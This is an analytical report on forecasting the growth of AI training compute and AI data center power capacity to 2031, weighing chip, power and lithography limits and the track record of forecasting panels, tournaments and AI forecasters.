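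Epoch AI assumed that the power capacity of US data centers could grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The leading developer might have a third of that and use 80% of its share, about 8 GW, for one run. The range of 2 to 45 GW reflects the uncertainty in these assumptions.

The data limit has the widest range. Developers measure data in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. A common rule is to train on 20 tokens for each of the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Compute is therefore 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens, so twice the data supports a training run with four times the compute. The web has about 500 trillion tokens of text. Images and video would add more, but Epoch AI's guesses for how many tokens one image is worth ranged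 from 2 to 290.

Epoch AI left out AI-generated data, which has since become more important. According to its September 2025 study *AI in 2030*, DeepSeek needed only tens of millions of tokens of human data to train its reasoning model R1, which then generated trillions of tokens for its own training.

Latency limits the size of a training run because a model has to finish learning from one batch of data before it starts the next, however many chips share the work. Even this limit is far off, since synchronizing data centers across the United States after each batch would take only about 110 milliseconds. That would allow 240 million batches in 300 days, enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

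### How much power would the largest run need?

Epoch AI also calculated how much power a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on an installation of 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it needed:

- Chips would do four times as much work per watt, improving by 28% a year.
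- Developers would train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which would double the work per watt again.
- The run would last three times as long, so it would need a third of the power at any moment.

Together these save a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200, and 200 times 27 MW is roughly 6 GW.

Later data change several of these numbers. In 2025 Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI found that the leading AI chips had become 40% more efficient each year. They also expected run length to grow by only 10% to 20% a year. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, not fourfold. The table shows what each change does over six years:

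| Assumption changed | Calculation | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) | 6 GW |
| Chips improve 40% a year | 5,000 ÷ (7.5 × 2 × 3) | 3 GW |
| Run length grows 10% a year | 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 1.8) | 9 GW |
| Compute grows fivefold a year | 15,600 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) | 18 GW |
| All three | 15,600 ÷ (7.5 × 2 × 1.8) | 16 GW |

The assumption that training runs will become three times as long still looks reasonable. Llama 3.1 took 72 days to train, so a run three times as long would take about seven months, which is less than the roughly nine months beyond which Epoch AI thinks runs stop being worthwhile. Switching to 8-bit numbers can double efficiency only once, so a forecast beyond 2030 can't include that gain again.

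Epoch AI and EPRI projected that the largest training runs would need 4 to 16 GW in 2030. The original 6 GW and two of the four variations above fall within that range. But they did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power, so the range describes demand if growth continues and gives little indication of how much power could be supplied.

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projected a run of about 10²⁹ FLOP that would need about 10 GW. That is half the compute and almost twice the power of the 2024 calculation. It extended the trend in power directly instead of deriving power from compute. Its projection implies more than three times as much power per unit of compute as the 2024 calculation, even though the same organization used both methods.

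### How the 2024 limits have held up

Training compute is roughly on the path that Epoch AI examined. Growing fourfold a year from the largest runs of 2024, it would have reached 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 and 8 × 10²⁶ in mid-2026. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, well above that path. According to Epoch AI, it was still the largest known run in mid-2026, which put the known record slightly below the path by then. From Grok 4, compute has to grow only threefold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

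Epoch AI's power limit was much too low. Its central estimate for 2030 was 30 GW, but US AI data centers may reach about 32 GW by the end of 2026. That figure assumes that all the AI chips sold by then need about 56 GW, that four-fifths of them are running, and that 72% of those are in the United States.

Epoch AI based its estimate of possible growth on what utilities and analysts expected to happen, an approach it acknowledged was conservative. Those forecasts turned out to be too low, so the estimate was too. A real ceiling on growth has to come from something that companies cannot easily increase, such as the number of machines that exist or the years it takes to build one.

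Chip supply has also grown faster than expected. TSMC had planned to raise its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, which would have taken it from about 34,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 87,000 two years later. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, so capacity has nearly doubled each year. Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require a world supply of about 100 million H100-equivalents. At recent growth rates, total sales will pass that number during 2027.

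### How long each step takes

Construction times limit how quickly companies can respond to demand, even when they have the money. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lead time at different levels of investment by an AI developer:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Less than $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
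| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI estimated from these figures that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

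Most of that delay depends on how investors behave. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so adding the extra lead time once would move the date only to about 2032. Epoch AI assumed that the delays would accumulate because investors would pay for one expansion and wait for the results before paying for the next. Investors have not waited this long. Anthropic alone has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, several times what it has spent so far. Epoch AI also acknowledged that a tenfold increase might add as little as four months.

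Some companies have built much faster than the table suggests. xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when a year or two was normal. According to Epoch AI, the company's second site, Colossus 2, went from no working chips in February 2025 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2026. Epoch AI had cited Meta's Hyperion campus as an example of a slow project, with completion expected in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects the campus to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

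Colossus is famous for how fast it was built, so it is a poor guide to the average. Epoch AI finds that gigawatt-scale data centers take about 2.1 years to build, near the short end of the range in the table. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from satellite images or permits. It usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished, unless the cooling or power equipment is still missing. It then estimates when the whole site reaches 1 GW. The dates are approximate because good images are infrequent and companies define "operational" differently.

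These times also leave out the search for land, power and permits. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) puts the whole process at 5.3 years for hyperscalers, including 2.3 years of construction, and 8.4 years for other developers, including 2.7 years of construction. At that pace, a smaller developer would have had to start in 2023 to open a site at the end of 2031. Many will have to go faster or buy a site already prepared by someone else.

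Construction times are most useful for forecasting the near future. Hyperion is the largest site on Epoch AI's list for January 2028. A company that broke ground today would need to build about twice as fast as usual to surpass it by then. A site already under construction could still do so if it is missing from the list or gets better chips than planned. The list is little help for 2031 because developers have not yet started most of the sites that will open that year.

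A new chip factory takes four to five years to build, so the factories that will make chips in 2031 are mostly those that companies have already planned or will approve in the next year or so.

### The shortage keeps moving

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory became the main shortage after TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, even though some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new memory production lines.

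The shortage shows up in prices and spending. The four largest US chip designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. A 2024 forecast based only on packaging capacity would have needed a new basis within a year.

Advanced logic, the circuits that do the computing, may be the next limit. The same four designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and AI memory in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. Phones and PCs used much of the rest, so AI companies could get more by outbidding phone and PC makers. As an illustration, if AI's use of advanced logic wafers doubled every year and total capacity stayed the same, its share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 96% in 2028. After that, AI's wafer use could grow only as fast as factory capacity.

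Dylan Patel, a chip analyst at SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that this room had already run out, because Nvidia had become TSMC's largest customer. That is hard to reconcile with a share of 12%, though the newest factories may be much fuller than average. Either way, any remaining room will probably run out well before 2031.

### How many chips can the machines make?

Patel expects the scarcest input by 2028 or 2029 to be ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on wafers. His calculation converts machines into gigawatts:

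1. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers, each of which goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes.
2. Memory and other chips raise the total to about 2 million passes.
3. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or roughly 590,000 passes a year. One gigawatt therefore takes about 3.5 machines working for a year.
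4. The world had 250 to 300 machines in early 2026. ASML was making about 70 a year, and Patel expected that to rise to about 100 by 2030, for a total of around 700.

If all 700 machines made only AI chips, they could supply 200 GW of them a year.

Europe 2031 used this estimate to check its forecast of the world's AI compute. It calculated that EUV machines could produce enough chips for 780 to 870 GW between 2026 and 2031, or 390 to 430 GW if half of their capacity went to AI. It forecasts about 370 GW by 2031, up from 30 GW at the start of 2026. Growth would slow from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold as the machines became scarce.

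This ceiling cuts off the top of the 29- to 330-fold statistical range for compute growth, as long as later chips need about as many EUV passes per gigawatt as Rubin. If AI's power needs doubled every year from 30 GW, they would reach 960 GW after five years, and the EUV machines could not make enough chips to use that much power even if they made nothing else. If chips became 40% more efficient each year, compute would grow faster than power, and 370 GW would provide about 66 times the compute of early 2026. Using the machines only for AI chips would raise that to about 160 times.

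ASML is already trying to raise the supply limit. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company had planned to increase capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. In October 2026, its chief executive said that even this would not fully meet demand and that ASML was looking for ways to expand further (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026).

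If those increases apply to EUV machines, ASML would make about 118 in 2028, more than Patel expected for 2030. But if output then stayed at 118 a year, the world would have about 790 machines by the end of 2030, only 13% more than 700. Raising AI's share of their capacity from half to three-quarters would add 50% to the supply of AI chips. The number of wafers phone and PC makers give up therefore matters at least as much to a forecast as the number of machines ASML builds. Patel's calculation also leaves out increases in the number of wafers each machine can process, which would raise the ceiling further.

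### Will power or chips run out first?

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, has two scenarios for data center capacity in the United States. Its main forecast is based on planned data center projects and reaches 118 GW in 2030. The other is based on a forecast of AI chip sales and assumes that nothing else limits construction. It is 42 GW higher in 2030, according to Utility Dive, and the gap grows to 63 GW by 2033.

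BloombergNEF attributes the gap to energy constraints and expects power to run short before chips do. The gap could close if companies replaced old chips sooner, installed more new ones abroad or bought fewer, or if developers built much faster than they ever have.

US data centers had about 47 GW at the end of 2025, and BloombergNEF expects 194 GW in 2035, an increase of 147 GW. The US grid has never connected more than about 10 GW of new data center demand in a year. Ten years at that rate would supply 100 GW, so data centers would have to get nearly 50 GW from gas plants on their own sites. Developers have announced 124 GW of such plants, but only a little over half of that capacity has a target date.

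Europe 2031's forecast looks hard to achieve by the same test. It gives the United States a little under 70% of the world's AI compute, or about 255 GW, by 2031. That is more than BloombergNEF expects for all US data centers in 2035. AI data centers would need to add nearly 50 GW a year, about five times the most the grid has ever added in a year. Europe 2031 calculated the US share by subtracting other regions' shares from the total, so it did not separately test whether the United States could power that much.

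But BloombergNEF's forecasts have also been too low. Its forecast for 2030 rose by 52% between December 2025 and July 2026, mostly because developers announced another 101 GW of projects. US capacity at the end of 2025 was 16% higher than BloombergNEF had forecast. Even the chip scenario it calls an upper bound is based on expected sales rather than on how many chips factories could make, so it will be too low if sales exceed the forecast. That scenario adds 325 GW worldwide between 2023 and 2033, less than Europe 2031 forecasts by 2031.

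Chip supply is still a useful check on local power forecasts, because each chip can go in only one place. Utility Dive reports that London Economics International, a consulting firm, added up forecasts of US data center demand for 2030 and found that they would require 90% of the world's chips. The firm called this unrealistic. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which commissioned the work, had an interest in that conclusion.

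The result depends heavily on the chip supply forecast. If the world made 25% more chips than the firm assumed, the same data centers would need 72% of them, which is the share of AI compute that the United States has received since 2022.

### Will anyone pay for it?

Supply limits cap what companies can build, but companies may choose to build less. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an analyst at Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Developers became more skeptical of very large training runs, even though the world's AI compute tripled that year, according to Epoch AI.

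Developers have also used much less of the available compute for a single training run than they could. Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that the largest run could use 26% of the world's AI chips. A year later, *AI in 2030* put the actual share at about 2.5%. At that share, the 2024 study's central estimate for the chip limit would fall from 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP to less than 10²⁹. Developers may raise the share if larger runs prove worthwhile, or they may keep most chips for experiments and for answering users.

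Funding is the main uncertainty in *AI in 2030*. The chips and equipment for the largest training run of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. Epoch AI thought AI revenue could grow fast enough to justify the spending, but it could not show that investors would agree.

Whether investors will pay also affects how quickly suppliers relieve shortages. By Patel's figures, the 3.5 EUV machines behind a gigawatt of AI chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data center costs about $50 billion, so AI companies can easily afford more machines. Suppliers are more cautious because they have been through several booms and busts and would be left with idle factories if demand fell. Some of ASML's customers now want to place orders for 2029 and even 2030, which should make it easier for the company to justify expanding.

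## Do expert panels, forecasting tournaments and AI systems predict better?

Pooled forecasts from tournaments and panels are usually more accurate than one person's, but most of the evidence comes from forecasts looking less than three years ahead. In a large 2022 tournament, pooled forecasts did not clearly beat a simple extension of past trends. The best AI systems now roughly match skilled human forecasters over weeks or months, but nobody has tested them over five years.

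### How a tournament works

In a forecasting tournament, many people predict the answers to the same questions, and each question has a date and a rule for deciding the answer. For example, *How powerful will the largest announced frontier data center*, on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, is about the largest data center that any company plans to build in the United States by the end of 2030. On December 18, 2026, the organizers will take the answer from the power column of Epoch AI's data.

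Precise rules prevent arguments later, but they can narrow the question. This question is about plans, so a forecaster could get it right without knowing what companies will build by 2030. When the question opened, the largest planned site was Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, with 3,328 MW due by 2027. In late 2026 Epoch AI expected 2,263 MW of IT power there in 2028, or about 2,700 MW with cooling.

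Many tournaments grade forecasts with the Brier score. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a data center will open on time, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% will score 0.16 on average, while one who says 60% or 100% will average 0.20.

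Organizers then pool the forecasts, usually by taking the average or the median. If three people say 60%, 70% and 90%, the average is 73%. If the event happens, their individual scores average 0.087, while the pooled forecast scores 0.071. Whether or not the event happens, the average forecast scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average, because squaring gives large errors extra weight. It can still score worse than the best individual forecast, and averaging doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake.

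### What happens over longer horizons?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts for political and economic forecasts in the 1980s. Their accuracy was only slightly lower on longer forecasts, although people often say, as Tetlock himself has, that it declined toward chance five years out. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser, reports that the experts' probabilities were off by an average of about 15 percentage points on forecasts of one or two years and about 16 on longer ones, mostly three to five years. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16% to 13%. Their accuracy had little room to fall because even their short forecasts were poor.

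Muehlhauser looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from old ones. Many were too vague to grade, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few included probabilities, and there was usually no simple method to compare them with.

Precise forecasts can be hard to grade too. In 1978, forecasters predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, but a study commissioned by Open Philanthropy marked the forecast wrong because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985. When a quantity changes slowly, a small error in size is a large error in timing. AI compute grows much faster, so at 2.5-fold growth a year, a forecast of half the actual amount is only about nine months behind.

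Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, graded forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that ran for up to 25 years. Forecasters had judged which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change. The table compares their average Brier scores with those of a simple rule, which gives every country the rate at which such events actually occurred:

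| Questions | Horizon | Forecasters | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 years | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 years | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 years | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The forecasters beat the rule in five of the six rows, even though the rule had the unfair advantage of using rates that nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. On borders, their scores were about a third better than the rule's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth better at 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than other forecasters, but specialists in border disputes did not.

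These results are encouraging, but they come from only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that rarely change, and say they posed easy questions in a placid period of history. The study is relevant to questions such as whether the United States will still restrict chip exports to China in 2031. It is much weaker evidence about AI compute, which can more than double in a year.

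### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, asked 169 people in 2022 to forecast risks to humanity. Some were experts on those risks, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, the first whose outcomes became known.

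Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated spending on compute. Superforecasters, for example, predicted $35 million for the largest AI experiment of 2024. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the spending question also had a 2030 deadline, so it will test an eight-year forecast.

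The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, but superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

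Individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still did not beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the two simple methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

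The pattern was different in an earlier tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyzed 69 questions and found that forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much on compute. However, some of the compute questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The forecasts were no worse at about two years than at less than one, which is reassuring about two-year forecasts but not about longer ones.

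### A panel on data centers

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them about hyperscale data centers, defined as sites of at least 100 MW. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, these sites had a total capacity of 36 GW worldwide in 2024. The median expert expected 92 GW at the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 86 GW.

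The experts' figure implies growth of about 17% a year. It already looks low, because BloombergNEF now expects 118 GW in the United States alone, although that includes smaller sites. The figure was closer to other forecasts when the panel answered. BloombergNEF then forecast about 78 GW, and the IEA's range for hyperscale sites worldwide was 62 to 108 GW. Panel members who read the same published forecasts can repeat the errors in them. The panel's first forecast for hyperscale capacity can't be checked until the end of 2026, so the panel has no track record on this subject yet.

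The panel's answers to different questions may also be inconsistent. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports that the experts expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030, up from 1%. If the country uses about 5,000 TWh a year, that is an average load of 40 GW. The 92 GW of hyperscale sites, at 60% of capacity, would draw an average of 55 GW. AI in the United States would then use almost three-quarters as much power as all the world's hyperscale sites use for all purposes. Some AI runs in smaller data centers, but a planner would still find the two medians hard to reconcile.

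The panel has already been far too cautious about AI's abilities. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. That score represents only five solved problems out of 15, but a five-year forecast should still hold for longer than a few weeks.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variance in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. A planner who uses one typical expert's range therefore leaves out about half of the variance. To cover both sources, the range would need to be about 1.4 times as wide, because width grows with the square root of variance.

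### Good on benchmarks, bad on revenue

Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
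| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, before its hardest tier existed | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Half of these people expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Even they predicted only about half of the revenue AI companies would have within a year.

Roughly half of the miss came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave participants a revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the old figure, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold from the newer one. The outdated figure and the underestimated growth each lowered the forecast by a factor of about 1.4. Pooling 421 answers could not correct the starting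 figure, because the survey had given everyone the same one.

Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey but predicted only $17 billion. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra then forecast that the same companies' revenue would be $110 billion a year in December 2026, with a 60% chance of falling between $60 billion and $300 billion. The top of that range is five times the bottom, for a forecast covering a single year. If each year's forecast error were proportionally as large and independent of earlier errors, the top of a 60% range for five years would be more than 35 times the bottom.

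### Why 33 hits in 69 reveal little about calibration

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Hardware was one of the weaker subjects, with three hits, one partial hit and four misses among predictions made up to 2024.

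Few commentators keep such a public record, but readers can't tell from this one whether the forecasters were well calibrated, because the predictions have no probabilities. If the forecasters gave each prediction a 50% chance, they should have expected about 35 hits, which is almost exactly what they got. If they gave each an 80% chance, they should have expected 55 and were badly overconfident. If partial hits count as misses, the same hit rate gives a Brier score of 0.25 in the first case and 0.35 in the second.

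A hit rate also depends on how hard the predictions are. The forecasters could have scored far better by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. They also grade their own predictions, some of which leave room for interpretation, such as "AGI 2027", the full text of one prediction in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

Many of the missed predictions came true later than forecast. In 2018 the report predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become part of the trade conflict between the United States and China within a year, but this didn't happen until 2022. A trader with a one-year deadline would have lost money on that prediction, but it could have helped someone planning a chip factory.

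### Have AI systems caught up with the best forecasters?

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, combines dataset questions, which come from statistics such as stock prices and economic figures, with market questions, which come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The answers don't exist yet when the systems make their forecasts, so no system can have learned them in training. In *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, expert forecasters clearly beat the best AI model.

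By October 2025, the gap between AI systems and superforecasters was small. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. The institute extended the trend and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. AI caught up slightly earlier than that. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, also ranked just above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

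Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from 2024, and that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. Teams do better than individuals, so a fair contest might still favor people. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned to collect new ones in fall 2026.

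Another weakness of the market questions is that ForecastBench shows the systems the current market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the site by August, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten the price. A high score may therefore mainly show that a system copies the market well. Few markets exist for questions such as how much power AI data centers will use in 2031, so a system would have little to copy.

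ForecastBench also covers too short a period to show how well AI systems predict five years ahead. A system can appear on the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts, and the benchmark began only in 2024, so no five-year forecast on it has come due.

A hindcast would normally be the quick way to fill this gap, but asking a model trained in 2026 to forecast 2021 to 2026 would partly test its memory, because its training data covers those years. The problem arises even over short periods. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on questions with known answers, but some of its search results contained information from after the forecast date. A fair five-year hindcast would need a capable model trained only on text from before 2021.

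### Starting from similar projects

In reference class forecasting, the forecaster looks at the outcomes of similar past projects before considering the details of the new one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned it into a method for construction budgets. The forecaster chooses a set of similar projects, works out how far each one missed its budget, and uses the spread of those misses to correct the new estimate.

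*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the planned and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Rail projects cost 45% more than planned on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. In 2004, Britain's transport department adopted corrections based on such data. A planner who wanted an 80% chance of keeping a new railway within budget had to add 57% to the original estimate.

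There is some direct evidence that the method reduces error. In 2016, Batselier and Vanhoucke compared it with common project forecasting methods and found it the most accurate for both cost and duration. It worked best when the past projects closely resembled the new one.

It is hard to say which past projects are comparable to data centers. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner give average cost overruns of 73% for information technology projects, 62% for buildings, 8% for power transmission and 1% for solar farms. A large AI campus can include all four. Evidence from data centers would be better, such as SynMax's finding that half of the listed capacity missed its date, but it comes mostly from smaller sites than the ones companies plan for 2031.

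The choice of reference class matters even more for demand, because it can reverse the direction of the correction. A planner would cut a forecast for 2031 after comparing it with utilities' forecasts since the 1970s, which have mostly been too high, but would raise it after comparing it with forecasts of AI spending since 2023, which have mostly been too low. The spending forecasts are closer in subject, but they covered only a year or two during a single boom, while the utilities' forecasts covered periods as long as the planner needs and extended through several recessions.

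### What carries over to five years

Pooling forecasts should still help at five years. Tetlock and colleagues found that it improved accuracy most at 25 years, probably because more of the disagreement between forecasters was random at that range. Reference classes also apply at five years, at least for costs and delays, because many of the projects in them took that long or longer to build.

A good short-term record is less useful for choosing whose long-term forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the most and least accurate forecasters on the first questions to come due had similar views of the long-term risks to humanity, so their scores could not settle disagreements about those risks. The questions that come due in 2030 will show whether the forecasters who were most accurate early on are also the most accurate over eight years.

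The results from ForecastBench do not carry over to five-year forecasts, and neither do the typical errors of one-year AI forecasts. Those forecasts were too low for revenue and too high for one coding test in the same year, so their errors can't be used as a general correction for 2031. Extending the trend is still a useful benchmark for any panel, but it succeeded in the 2022 tournament over only two or three years, and the trend has more time to change over five.

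## How would a careful forecast for the end of 2031 be made today?

A careful forecast made in December 2026 might put the world's AI data center power capacity at about 285 GW at the end of 2031, with a 90% range of 100 to 710 GW. Capacity today is about 60 GW. The forecast depends on many judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably change any number marked "assumed".

### Writing a question that can be decided

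"AI data center capacity" is too vague to forecast. Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) puts today's capacity at 2.3 GW, while Epoch AI estimated that the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, so the two must be counting different things.

A better question is: how much facility power would it take to run, at full load, all the AI chips sold worldwide from January 1, 2026 through December 31, 2031? It needs a few rules:

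- **Unit.** The answer is the chips' total rated power multiplied by 2.5, to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overhead.
- **Service life.** Chips count for six years after their sale (assumed), so those sold before 2026 drop out.
- **Source.** The answer comes from Epoch AI's database of chip sales as it stands on June 30, 2032.
- **Backup.** If Epoch AI stops publishing, three referees chosen in advance apply the same method to chipmakers' financial reports. If their answers differ by more than a factor of 1.25 (assumed), nobody scores the forecast.

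The forecast has to specify one multiplier because Epoch AI uses more than one. It multiplies rated power by 2.5 in its power estimate, but describes total power as roughly twice the chips' rating in the documentation for its chip sales data. Switching from 2.5 to 2 in 2030 would cut the answer by a fifth even if the data centers stayed the same.

A careful forecast would specify the date on which its source will be checked, because early figures are incomplete. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's annual report on AI, put the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's later figure for the end of 2025 was about 20 million. The lower figure probably omits part of the last quarter.

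The service life matters because Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips. That makes little difference while sales grow quickly, but by 2031 most chips sold before 2026 will probably be out of use. The question still includes chips that have been sold but don't yet have a building to go in, because sales are easier to track than installations.

### How much capacity is there now?

Epoch AI's quarterly table lists the rated power of each type of chip sold. The entries through September 2025 add up to 10.9 GW. Assuming the last quarter of 2025 added 2.4 GW, the total was 13.3 GW. Multiplying that by 2 to 2.5 gives 27 to 33 GW, so "about 30 GW" is a fair starting point for 2026.

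The forecast starts a year later, and there are several ways to bring the figure up to date:

- Compute grows 2.6-fold during 2026 and the average chip becomes 40% more efficient, which gives 56 GW.
- Total power doubles, as it roughly has each year, which gives 60 GW.
- The rated power of chips sold in 2026 is twice that of chips sold in 2025, which gives about 70 GW. Sales in the first three quarters of 2025 were twice those of a year earlier by this measure.

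The first method's estimate may be too low because chips already in use do not become more efficient. A central figure of 60 GW is reasonable, with a 90% range of 45 to 80 GW (assumed).

Electricity use offers a rough check on the starting figure. According to Tom's Hardware, Gartner expects AI servers to use 175 TWh in 2026, an average of 20 GW. Chip capacity averaged about 45 GW over the year. Removing cooling and assuming that four-fifths of the chips were running at 60% load reduces this to 17 GW. The two results are close enough that the starting figure is unlikely to be off by a factor of two.

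### Three separate estimates

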